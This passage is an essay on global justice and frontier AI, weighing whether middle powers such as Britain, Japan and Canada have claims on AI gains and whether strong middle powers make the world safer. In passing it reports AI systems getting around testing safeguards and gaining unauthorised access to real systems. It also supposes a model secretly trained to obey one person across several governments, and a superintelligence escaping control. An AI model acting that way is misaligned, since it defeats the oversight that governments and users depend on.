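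The pastoral people can also change course, which a country without frontier AI may not be able to do. *Global Justice and Domestic Institutions* (2003), a set of university course notes, finds that Rawls's view assumes a people has this ability. On his view, a people that dislikes its standard of living can save more, borrow or improve its technology, so a gap like the fivefold one between the United States and Costa Rica needn't damage its self-respect. The notes object that access to technology, trade and finance may depend on global institutions. If so, decent institutions at home aren't enough to let a people decide its own future, which the duty of assistance was meant to make possible. AI could easily be such a case, because if Washington decides whether Japan may use the best systems, Japan can't get them by saving more. So Rawls's own reasoning seems to give Japan a claim to access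 on reasonable terms, though not to an equal income.

Rawls did allow that a gap between peoples is unjust when it spoils relations between them, for instance by preventing them from negotiating treaties as equals or by tempting the richer one to interfere. A gap that left one state with 99% of world output would probably do both. But this is an objection to the gap's effects, not to the gap itself.

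### Whether justice stops at the border

Rawls worked out his domestic principles by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own class or talents. Charles Beitz replied in 1979 that they shouldn't know their nationality either. He argued that trade and investment already join the world in one scheme of cooperation, so national boundaries don't limit what people owe each other. He concluded that the world economy should be arranged to benefit the worst-off people anywhere as much as possible.

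Pogge (1994) points out in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* that it makes little difference whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but a great deal whether she is born in Mexico or the United States. Americans need to justify their better prospects to Mexicans, and being born on the other side of a border seems as arbitrary a reason as skin colour. Pogge would apply the difference principle to the whole world, but against Rawls he defends only the weaker claim that a plausible theory of global justice must be sensitive to inequalities between countries.

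If the leader produced 99% of world output, the result would be unjust under a worldwide difference principle unless every alternative left the poorest people worse off. That would be very hard to show, because about 1% of the leader's output would double what everyone else has. But under this principle the money would go to the world's poorest people, and Britain might not get any.

Brian Barry doubted that trade creates this sort of obligation. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times, but we don't think this made them members of a single enterprise who owed each other a fair share. Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake base the obligation on state coercion instead. A state forces its citizens to obey laws on property, contracts and taxes, which do a lot to determine who gets rich. Blake thinks principles of economic equality are what justify this coercion to the people subject to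 it. Nagel adds that a state acts in its citizens' name, which makes them partly responsible for its rules. Canadians live under Canadian law and have no vote in American elections, so on this view Americans don't owe them the economic equality they owe one another.

In Nagel's view, the 99% world would contain no injustice between countries. Americans would have humanitarian duties to people who were starving or under attack, but no duty to narrow the gap. Blake thinks states should also help everyone to live under a legitimate government that can meet their basic needs. But the British already have such a government, so neither philosopher gives them a claim to a larger share.

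On this view, Canadians have no claim on American wealth beyond basic help while Canada is independent. If the United States annexes Canada and makes them full citizens, they gain a claim to equality with people who are hundreds of times richer. Blake and Nagel can explain this oddity, because the Canadians would now live under American coercion. But it shows that fairness and self-government can conflict, since a Canadian who cared only about her economic share might do best to ask for annexation.

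The claim that states don't coerce foreigners is also open to doubt. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that countries in effect have little choice but to follow the World Trade Organization's rules, because they would otherwise lose access to world markets. American control over access to frontier AI could work the same way. Even if it does, the obvious remedy for a wrongful threat is to stop making it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says about similar complaints against the WTO, and it's not clear why the victim would also be entitled to equal wealth.

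Simon Caney thinks none of these relationships matter. He imagines two societies that know of each other but have no contact, one rich and one extremely poor, and compares two people, one from each, who are equally able, hard-working and needy. He can't see why it is fair that one of them has so much more. Blake answers by imagining that the world has become completely just, and then the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Its inhabitants own a few diamonds each and are much richer than the average person. Caney's principle implies that the Atlanteans must share their diamonds, and that the world has become unjust merely because we discovered someone better off.

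Blake's example is convincing about diamonds, partly because nobody in it is poor. If the Atlanteans could cheaply cure a disease that was killing people elsewhere, most of us would think they had to help. But we'd think so because of the disease, and we'd think the same if the Atlanteans were only slightly richer than the people dying. So a large gap in wealth between comfortable peoples probably isn't unjust in itself. Anyone who wants to show that Britain has a claim on the gains from AI needs to say how the leading AI state differs from Atlantis.

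### Claims on the gains from AI

Unlike Atlantis, which got rich without anyone's help, the leading AI state relies on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. One might argue that the countries that made its lead possible should share in the benefits.

But the suppliers sold these things at a price they accepted. Someone who sells a miner a shovel isn't usually entitled to part of the gold. Much of the philosophical literature on unfairness in voluntary trade concerns parties whose weak starting position makes them accept bad terms. The only maker of an indispensable machine isn't in that position. Its price may turn out to be very low compared with what AI is eventually worth, but the company took less risk than the investors who bought the machine. The argument also doesn't help middle powers that supply little. If contribution creates a claim, the Dutch have a much stronger claim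 than the British, and the miners who dig up the metals may have a stronger claim than either.

Data seems a more promising basis for a claim because AI companies trained their models on text and pictures that people all over the world made, and took a lot of it without asking or paying. Pogge's proposal for natural resources suggests how such a claim might work. Under his global resources tax, each people would control its own oil and minerals but pay a tax on what it extracted, because humankind keeps something like a minority stake in the planet. The Saudis could leave their oil in the ground, but if they pumped it, everyone would have a claim to some of the benefit. By analogy, a company could train on humanity's writings as long as it shared part of the profits.

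The analogy is imperfect. Oil that one country burns is gone, whereas a novel is still there after a model has learned from it. Pogge's tax compensates people who are excluded from a resource, and training doesn't exclude anyone. Writers and translators who lose work to a model have a clearer complaint, but it belongs to them as individuals, and an American translator has it as much as a Japanese one. Much of what the models learn, such as grammar and calculus, came from people who died long ago. If anyone inherits a stake in that, presumably everyone does equally, which would give India a claim over twenty times as large as Britain's.

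The third possible ground is risk. Anton Leicht argues that most countries without frontier models will by default get all the risk from AI spreading through their societies and very little of the benefit. Suppose criminals use an American model to shut down hospitals in Canada, while Americans earn nearly all the profits from the model. Canadians haven't consented to the danger and can't vote for the people who regulate the company that built it. We normally say that someone who endangers others for his own gain must protect them or pay for the damage.

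This is the best of the three grounds, since it doesn't depend on any controversial view about who owns what. Leicht exaggerates in saying that other countries get *all* the risk, because Americans also live with their own models. He also accepts that Europeans may be fine in absolute terms, with better products and cheaper goods. The argument supports a fairly limited claim for Canadians, to protection, compensation and some say over how much danger they face. It doesn't require Canada to be anywhere near as rich as the United States. If the danger is that an uncontrolled AI kills everyone, compensation is useless and only the say matters. Malians face the same models with fewer engineers to protect them, so they have at least as good a claim.

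### The poorest people

This last point applies to the whole case. Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and Canada are among the richest countries in the world, and a theory that takes global inequality seriously will usually give them low priority. They are well past the point at which Rawls thought the duty to assist ends. *Global justice without end?* (2005) argues that he set that point too low, and that assistance should continue until a society respects the right to an adequate standard of living, but Britain is past that point too. Some philosophers also think that former colonial powers owe compensation for their empires, in which case Britain, France and Japan are more likely to owe compensation than to be owed it.

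Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) suggests how much is at stake for poorer countries. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder, and the post presents a simple model of what happens if AI arrives in poorer economies later than in rich ones. An economy consists of tasks that either people or machines do. If machines do a share $f$ of them, output is

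$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines and $L$ is the number of workers. A country can keep building machines much faster than its workforce grows, so the economy grows faster when fewer tasks depend on people. In the central scenario, it takes the leading economies 15 years to automate everything, at which point they grow by 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years behind.

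Poor countries lag in automation because it saves employers less money there. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer would lose $48,000, and so waits until robots are cheap enough. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country adopts them about ten years later, because a tenfold fall in cost takes about 3.3 halvings. Poor countries also have higher interest rates and less reliable electricity, which raise the effective cost of the machines.

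A constant lag produces a growing income gap because growth is speeding up. Coefficient Giving compares this to two cyclists thirty seconds apart, whose separation in distance grows when the leader reaches a downhill stretch. If AI adds $b(t)$ to the leaders' growth rate in year $t$, it adds only $b(t-10)$ to the followers', and the leaders pull away for as long as the boost is greater than it was ten years before. Over the model's 25 years, the followers miss ten years of growth at the top rate. If growth without AI is 2% a year (assumed here for simplicity), full automation adds 16 percentage points, and missing ten years of that divides the followers' income by $e^{10 \times 0.16}$, or about 5.

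That matches the published result. By the end, average incomes among the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China are higher than they are now, but only about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag. By the post's estimate, each year of faster adoption is worth about $42.6 trillion in present-day terms, more than a third of what the world produces in a year.

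The author is open about the assumptions behind these figures. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. The model also depends on robots being able to do nearly all physical work. If they can't, countries with many young workers could specialise in that work, and the author accepts that the main point would matter much less. The ten-year lag is a guess based on history. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. AI might shorten the lag, for example by doing the work of chemical engineers whom a Nigerian factory can't find. But Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, argued that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity, and that AI could take away the low-wage manufacturing through which a few others caught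 up. The author agrees that assuming a fixed lag is probably too optimistic.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the growth rate. If full automation brought growth to 5% instead of 18%, the same simple calculation would show poorer countries losing about a quarter of their income from the ten-year lag, not four-fifths. The $42.6 trillion estimate is therefore not very reliable. But the model still gives good reason to expect Malawi to lose much more from delay than Japan. A rich country where machines were only 20% less favourable than in the United States would be less than a year behind under the lag formula, provided it could buy them. Japan's main risk would be that someone refuses to sell it the machines, whereas Malawi can fall far behind even if everyone is willing to sell to it.

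Some middle powers are poor. India, which has a huge population, is one of the countries the model predicts will lag. Helping India keep up would be a large part of any plan for the world's poor, and fairness could strongly support it, but the same reason wouldn't support helping Canada, which is rich.

### Bargaining for others, or forming a club

A defender of the middle powers could reply that the poorest countries have little to bargain with. Malawi, for example, has no lithography machines to withhold. If Europe, Japan and India are strong enough to negotiate with the leading AI state, they might get better terms for everyone, perhaps including benefit-sharing. They might do this because they want Malawi's support in international bodies, or because they want to hold the leader to principles that apply to them too. Davidson's argument that states which bargain with one another tend to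 appeal to shared norms would support this.

Strong middle powers might also help unintentionally. If Japanese and Korean companies competed with American ones to sell robots, prices could fall faster. In the model, if machine costs halved every two years rather than every three, the lag for a country with a tenfold cost disadvantage would fall from ten years to under seven. At least some of the competition would have to come from countries that had kept up in AI.

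But the middle powers could as easily look after themselves. Leicht would ideally like a coalition of the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan to build a frontier model. All of these are rich, or mostly rich in the EU's case, and the list includes neither India nor any African country. His other main proposal is that allies build data centres for American companies in return for the same access to models that American customers get. A country without spare electricity or cheap capital can't offer that. A club like this might leave poorer countries worse off than if its members had done nothing, because its projects would compete with theirs for scarce chips and investment. Coefficient Giving already expects capital to flow from poor countries to rich ones during the takeoff, which would raise interest rates in the poor ones.

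The record gives some reason to doubt that middle powers would bargain for poorer countries. Pogge argues that wealthy states, not only the United States, have shaped the rules of the world economy to suit themselves at the expense of the poor. His critics reply that he overstates how much of global poverty these rules cause. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that Europe, Canada and Japan used their bargaining power on behalf of poorer countries, and it would be odd to assume they'll start once AI raises the stakes. A middle-power strategy that claimed to be fair to the world would need to include poorer countries' access in the deal itself.

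It also matters whether the help is given as a gift or as something owed. If AI for Malawi is a gift, the giver can attach conditions, such as support for its foreign policy. Tan argues that a transfer required by justice corrects a distribution that was wrong to begin with, so the richer country is handing over what was never rightfully its own. Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the global poor*, calls it a serious and harmful error to think of obligations to the poor as donations. If middle powers demanded AI access as something the leader owed them but offered it to Africa as aid, they would have trouble justifying the difference.

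### Counting states and counting people

"Fairness between states" could mean treating each state equally or treating each person equally, and the two can lead to very different results. Canada has about 41 million people and India has about 1.45 billion. Suppose the leading state sets aside a trillion dollars of its gains for the two countries. Splitting the money equally between the countries would give about $12,000 to every Canadian and $345 to every Indian, while splitting it equally among their people would give everyone about $670. A Canadian who calls the equal split between countries fair has to explain why an Indian should get a thirty-fifth as much as she does.

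The choice also affects which countries it would be best to keep from falling behind. Suppose the leader will share its best AI either with Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea, or with India. Counting states, sharing with the four does more for equality. Counting people, sharing with India reaches about five times as many, and they start out much poorer. Pogge's resources tax counts people, since it would pay the governments of the poorest societies according to their income per head and their population. (He leaves out inequality within a country, because a government could get more money by neglecting its poor.)

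Counting states equally makes more sense for independence and standing than for sharing the gains from AI. Canada's 41 million people shouldn't have to obey India's 1.45 billion just because there are more Indians, but the reasons for letting Canada govern itself don't justify giving each Canadian a larger income than an Indian. People, not states, need food and medical care, so it's better to count people when deciding who should get the gains. Most of those with the strongest claims live outside the rich middle powers.

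## The case that strong middle powers protect everyone

Someone in Malawi or Ohio can think Canada has no claim to a larger share of the gains from AI and still want Canada to be strong, because she thinks strong middle powers make the whole world safer. Davidson's essay, published by Forethought, lists six benefits of this kind. Each depends on a chain of causes, so it is no more likely than the least likely step. Davidson gives most of them a line or two and doesn't spell out the steps.

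### One failure or five

If the United States dominated the world and then became a tyranny, no free country would be strong enough to oppose it. Davidson calls this a single point of failure, an engineering term for a part whose breakdown stops the whole machine. If several countries were strong, some of them might stay free.

To illustrate with an invented number, suppose every state has a 20% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If one state dominates the world, there's a 20% chance that the whole world ends up under tyranny. If five equal states share the world and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five become tyrannies is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. But each fifth of the world still has a 20% chance of ending up under tyranny, so the expected share is still 20%. The chance that at least one of the five becomes a tyranny is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

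So dividing the world into five doesn't by itself reduce the expected amount of tyranny. It replaces a one-in-five chance of losing everything with a two-in-three chance of losing something. Whether that's better depends on what the free states and the tyrannies then do to each other. When some states fail and others survive, the tyrannies hold about 30% of the world on average. Let $c$ be the chance that they conquer the rest, and $r$ the chance that the free states rescue the people living under them. The expected share lost is then roughly

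$$0.2 + 0.67\,(0.7c - 0.3r)$$

because a conquest loses the other 70% of the world, while a rescue regains only 30%. Five states do better than one on this measure only if rescue is well over twice as likely as conquest.

Someone who mainly fears losing everything can accept worse odds. For her, five states are better as long as $c$ is below about 30%, since 30% of 67% is 20%. Her fear is reasonable, because a world tyranny with an AI police force might last for centuries with nobody outside to put pressure on it. A single surviving free country could shelter dissidents, show people elsewhere that another way of life is possible, and perhaps outlast the tyrannies.

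The argument's weakest assumption is that the survivors can protect themselves. A tyranny could ruin its neighbours without conquering them by releasing an engineered disease, and the model should count that as part of $c$. The present world is also far from having five equal states. Suppose one state has 96% of the world's power and four others have 1% each. There's still a 20% chance of losing at least 96% of the world, and the survivors would then face a tyranny 96 times as strong as any of them. Four independent countries of that size would be worth having, but they would offer little protection.

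The assumption that the states fail independently is doubtful too, because most of the best models come from two countries. If five governments run their police and armies on the same model, someone who has secretly trained it to obey him could take over all five at once. Suppose there's a 10% chance of a shared disaster like this, and each state's total risk stays at 20%. The chance that all five fail rises from 0.03% to about 10%. Davidson's plan doesn't help, because he wants middle powers to use as much American frontier AI as they can get and doesn't recommend that they develop their own. To limit the shared risk, they would have to run at least their most sensitive systems on something else.

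### Sturdier democracies and a better leader

In the model, every state had the same chance of failing. Davidson thinks many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one, and if so, dividing power does reduce expected tyranny. If the United States stays at 20% and the other four states drop to 10% each, the expected share lost falls from 20% to 12%, and the chance that at least one state fails falls from 67% to 48%.

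For this to work, a middle power has to stay democratic as AI makes it stronger. Japan's democracy may be sturdy partly because its government needs soldiers who will obey, taxpayers who will pay and officials who will turn up to work. If machines can replace these people, Japan's good record over the past eighty years is weaker evidence that it will stay democratic. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which tries to predict what states would do if AI advanced fast and nobody coordinated to prevent dangerous development, adds that democracies are particularly vulnerable to mass manipulation. These problems could bring Japan's risk of losing its democracy closer to America's, though they're no reason to think Japan's is higher.

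Davidson also expects middle powers to want a democratic and competitive United States, but that preference matters only if it changes what Americans do. The clearest way it could do so is through AI companies. Davidson recommends that middle powers build data centres for American AI firms, which he says would strengthen the firms in dealings with their own government. He recalls that Washington threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that its AI wouldn't be used for legal mass surveillance. A company with half its computers and customers abroad could refuse such a demand more safely, though it could also more safely refuse a reasonable demand from an elected government.

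It's harder to see how foreigners would keep American elections fair. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage Europeans to keep regulating American AI companies. He says American advocates of AI safety already have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European ideas. If foreign support embarrasses people who want AI regulation, it could also embarrass people who want independent courts.

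Middle powers may also have to choose between improving the United States and staying on good terms with it. Davidson suggests that they back American foreign policy so that Washington has a reason to keep them strong. A British government that relied on this bargain would hesitate to criticise a president who ignored a court ruling. ECFR reports that the United States, meanwhile, is using its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

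### Trying different political systems

AI may force societies to answer questions that no constitution has had to settle, such as how people will live if nobody will pay for their work, or how to stop whoever commands a robot army from using it at home. If Denmark, Japan and India each try something different, as Davidson would like, other countries can see what works and copy it.

The weakest step in the argument is that countries will copy systems that work better elsewhere. Rulers who benefit from a bad system have no reason to adopt a better one, even if the evidence is clear. It may not be, because there would be only a few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways. It could also take twenty years to find out whether a new welfare system works, and if AI improves fast enough, the leading state may have decided for everyone by then.

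The EU's AI Act is a small example of such an experiment. Leicht describes it as an unpopular law that reflected the best and worst assumptions of 2023 and whose enforcement has been repeatedly delayed. He also doubts that its transparency rules achieve much more than California's frontier AI law, SB-53. If he's right, other countries have learned from Europe's mistakes, while Europeans have lived with the consequences.

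California's law also raises a problem for the argument, because it shows that different laws can be tested within one country. A dominant United States could let its states, or even the countries it controlled, try out different laws. But it probably wouldn't allow an experiment that threatened its own power, such as a new way of limiting what a government may do with its AI. Independent countries could try that without its permission. Keeping them independent therefore adds fewer experiments than it first seems, but they include some of the most important ones.

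### A brake on AI development

Middle powers might also press the United States and China to slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that many people see around a 10% chance of AI advances causing human extinction. If middle powers had, for illustration, a one-in-twenty chance of getting a slowdown that halved a 10% risk, trying would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, saving about 20 million lives in expectation. Even a little influence could therefore matter a great deal. But if the attempt raised the chance of an equally deadly war by a quarter of a point, that would cancel the benefit.

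For the middle powers to bring about a slowdown, they must want one, have something the leaders need, and stay united when the leaders retaliate. Both the United States and China must also give way, or one of them will carry on alone.

The best recent evidence of what middle powers want is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the statement, and Stubb's office published it on 21 September. Leaders from 20 countries signed it, including Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Kenya and South Africa, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

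The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

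The statement's organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The statement isn't binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it leaves the thresholds unspecified. The mandatory testing that the signatories asked for might still slow development slightly, since it could delay a dangerous model. But testers need the companies' cooperation, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic for the first time didn't give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to its latest model, according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026).

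The day after the statement came out, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Stubb hopes that the United States and China will eventually join, because he thinks some safeguards are in both countries' interest. If they joined for that reason, though, the middle powers would have restrained them by persuasion, which even a weak country can attempt.

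Support has grown since then. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr count more than 30 leaders behind the call. They propose that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing and independent audits. Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft backed a later declaration led by France. Its signatories agreed to share information and build early-warning systems for serious incidents, but the agreement is voluntary. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* interviewed Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher, who did not object to the declaration's contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

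*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outside country continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. If enough countries joined, each superpower would gain by joining too, because it could then help the coalition isolate its rival.

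The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. The countries behind the September statement, counting the whole EU, produce more than a fifth of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's population. To reach the population threshold, they would need India or several other very populous countries to join. They also gave up almost nothing by signing the statement, whereas they could lose their trade with the United States by joining the treaty.

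Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what it would take, but argues that those requirements make it infeasible. It gives members no way to back out and offers large rewards to any country that defects. If the Netherlands and Japan both stopped selling chipmaking equipment to the United States, Washington could offer Japan alone guaranteed access to AI and continued military protection in return for resuming sales. Japan would be tempted, and the Dutch, knowing this, might never stop selling. Acting together spreads the harm from retaliation, as Conjecture and ControlAI intend, but it doesn't remove the temptation to defect. Only a government that really believed superintelligence might destroy its country would be likely to hold out.

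The United States also has many ways to apply pressure. Brookings expects Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage even a much milder middle-power project. A draft State Department letter from the summer of 2026 warns members of the American-led supply-chain group against "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with Washington's expectations, though Reuters couldn't establish whether the department had sent it. Brookings advises middle powers not to treat their supplies of chipmaking equipment and memory as leverage, since this would invite a confrontation.

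A coalition of middle powers would work best early on, when few governments are frightened enough to join one, and by the time more are, it may be too late. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may put up with complete economic isolation for a chance at total victory. And as companies automate more of the American and Chinese economies, both countries will need foreign suppliers less, so middle powers will lose leverage.

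So middle powers can't do much to restrain the leaders at present. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an adviser at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause. But this doesn't count against strengthening middle powers, and the adviser took it as a reason to build a coalition. Leicht also thinks that countries with an important place in the chip supply chain have real leverage, although using it today would be "economically suicidal". He thinks middle powers might still affect AI development from a position of strength, which they would reach by pursuing their national interests.

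If he's right, another difficulty is that countries that grew strong through AI might no longer want to slow it down. The governments pushing hardest for global safeguards are mainly in countries that use AI but don't host the leading companies, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Britain and France, which have more of an AI industry than most middle powers, weren't among the first signatories in September. Two countries don't prove much, and France went on to lead its own declaration. Still, a middle power with a frontier company could easily become another competitor. The country best placed to slow AI down would be one that AI companies depended on but that didn't need to win the race itself, such as one that made their chipmaking machines.

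Leicht suggests a safer way for middle powers to protect others. They can't regulate American models effectively, so if they're worried about misuse, they have to pay for defences against it. These might include better network security or faster detection of diseases, and other countries could use them too. The US government wouldn't have to agree, and the defences would help even if AI development never slowed. But they would do little against a superintelligence that had escaped control, which is the danger a brake is meant to prevent.

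### Bargaining on terms others can accept

A dominant state can get its way by giving orders, but countries that need each other's consent have to offer reasons beyond their own wishes. Davidson expects this to bring out their better values, for instance when they divide up resources in space.

A country that argues from self-interest can still commit itself to more than it intended. Suppose the United States, India and Norway have to divide the metal in an asteroid. The United States proposes dividing it by investment, India by population, and Norway equally among all countries. Each has picked the principle that gives it the most. But none of them can openly propose to take everything, and once India has argued that people count equally, it will find it embarrassing to deny Nigeria a share on the same basis.

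The September statement has some of this character. Its signatories promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Finland and Norway had good reason to include this promise because they were seeking support from all over the world, including from Kenya and South Africa. The promise hasn't required any sacrifice from them yet, which is the weak point of the whole argument. Governments can talk about fairness in public and then divide things according to strength, though a state with 99% of world output may not even need to talk about fairness.

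As with access to AI, the poorest countries may get nothing from a bargain they take no part in. Adding Malawi to the asteroid talks would help only if the others needed its agreement, and the more countries that must agree, the more easily one of them can block a good deal. A single state could prevent an agreement to stop work on a dangerous technology, Davidson's other example, by refusing to sign.

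## The case for putting global welfare first

Every benefit on Davidson's list, from fewer tyrannies to slower AI development, is ultimately a benefit to people. Some philosophers think that only *global welfare* matters, meaning how well all people's lives go, counted equally wherever they live. On this view, states, like hospitals, deserve protection only to the extent that people would live worse without them.

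### States as lifeguards

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer is the best-known defender of this view. *One World, by Peter Singer* (Hadsell, 2003), a review of his book on globalisation, quotes him as writing that "National sovereignty has no intrinsic moral weight." In his view, a state is sovereign only to the extent that it is able and willing to protect its people.

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) explains what states would be for if global welfare came first. When a swimmer is in trouble off a crowded beach, everyone there has a duty to help, but if they all swam out at once they would get in each other's way and several people might drown. Appointing a lifeguard works better, and the lifeguard's special duty is just everybody's general duty assigned to one person. Goodin thinks national boundaries similarly assign each person one protector, and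 that if a state can't protect its people, others should help it or reorganise it.

Critics answered that a poor state could then volunteer to become a rich state's colony. Goodin replied that this would follow only if its citizens had no very strong interest in national autonomy and the colonial power looked after them instead of exploiting them. He suspected that people find the idea absurd because they doubt that one of these conditions would be met. So for Goodin, whether the bloodless annexation of Canada was wrong would depend on how much Canadians minded and how well Washington treated them.

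Hadsell objects that this reasoning sounds fine to Americans, who are unlikely to be invaded, and much worse to people in countries that might be. Like Gädeke, she asks who would get to decide. Singer has a good answer in R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, which he relies on in *Outsiders* (2004). On this view, people calculate badly in the heat of the moment, especially when their own interests are involved, so they should normally follow simple rules and judge those rules by their consequences at calmer times. A powerful state is a very biased judge of whether its neighbours would be happier under its rule, so a firm rule against conquest probably does more good than letting powerful states decide case by case.

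But that rule protects countries only from attack. It gives Britain no reason to care about its share of world output.

### Rich, healthy and outranked

Suppose an American AI discovers a cure for dementia, and a British family can buy it for the price of a course of antibiotics. Their mother recognises them again, and it makes no difference to her whether Britain produces 3% of the world's output or 0.04%. If the British are also twice as rich as before, live ten more healthy years and still elect their own Parliament, it's hard to say whose life is worse because the country fell behind.

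The history of inventions supports this view. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two examples. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died. Volvo took out an open patent on the three-point seat belt in 1959, which let any manufacturer use the design for free. The belt has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone, and people didn't have to be Swedish citizens or Volvo shareholders to benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from a claim to a say in governing it. Britain could therefore receive all the material benefits it was due while having no power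 at all.

Singer quotes Karl Marx's classic objection that a small house is good enough while the neighbours' houses are small, but seems like a hut if somebody builds a palace next door. Singer accepts that comparisons matter somewhat, but he doubts that people compare themselves with everybody. People in rural Mississippi probably don't measure their incomes against New Yorkers', while many Mexicans in Tijuana do look across the border. He also thinks it more urgent to end *absolute poverty*, the hunger and disease that are bad whatever anyone else has, than to help people whose adequate houses are near palaces. Britons might see a fabulously rich America on their phones, and envy could take away some of their gains, but the cure for dementia would work just as well.

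Money and effort spent on national standing also can't go to other causes. Suppose Britain spends $1 billion on an AI model whose main attraction is that it's British, and that a cheap health programme can save a child's life for $5,000. The same money could save 200,000 children. The $5,000 is an assumption, but it's 25 times the figure of about $200 that One Country's *An appeal to logic on national sovereignty* attributes to Singer's book. The cost per life would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out, but even at ten times the cost, the money would save 20,000 children. A British model might save lives too, for example by keeping hospitals running if Washington cut off access. Its defenders would have to argue for it on that basis, because national pride would count for little against children's lives.

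### A hundredfold growth that leaves most people behind

None of this means a dominant leader would be good for global welfare, as an example with invented growth rates shows. Suppose the world produces 100 units today. The leader has 4% of the world's people and produces 25 units, and everyone else produces 75. In world A, output grows tenfold everywhere. In world B, total output grows a hundredfold, to 10,000 units, but the leader has 99% of it. In both worlds, populations stay the same and all incomes within a given group grow at the same rate.

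An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A common way to allow for this is to treat welfare as the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to welfare, whether she starts with $1,000 or $50,000. In world A, everyone gains $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. In world B, the leader's citizens become 396 times as rich, but everybody else becomes only a third richer, so the average gain is

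$$0.04\,\ln\frac{9900}{25} + 0.96\,\ln\frac{100}{75} \approx 0.52$$

World B is ten times richer than world A, yet the average gain in welfare is less than a quarter as large. For the two to match, the leader in world B would have to give away a share $s$ of its output such that

$$0.04\,\ln\frac{9900(1-s)}{25} + 0.96\,\ln\frac{100+9900s}{75} = \ln 10$$

which gives $s \approx 0.055$, or about 5.5%.

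| | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Average gain in log income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25 | 75 | |
| World A | 250 | 750 | 2.30 |
| World B, nothing shared | 9,900 | 100 | 0.52 |
| World B, 5.5% shared | 9,355 | 645 | 2.30 |

After the transfer, the leader still has about 94% of world output. Its citizens are 374 times as rich as today, and everyone else is 8.6 times as rich. So someone who cares only about welfare can accept an enormous relative decline in the middle powers, provided the leader shares. She would also want the leader to give away far more than 5.5%. Ignoring any effect on incentives, average log income is highest when everyone has the same income, which would mean giving away about 96%. The leader could match world A with less than 5.5% if it gave to the poorest people first.

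Even without sharing, world B is better than today's world, because nobody has become poorer. Its average gain equals that from a 67% rise in everyone's income. If holding the leader back would leave the world only 50% richer, anyone using this measure should prefer to let it pull ahead. World A makes the middle powers' cause look good partly because of the assumption that they can keep up without slowing growth much.

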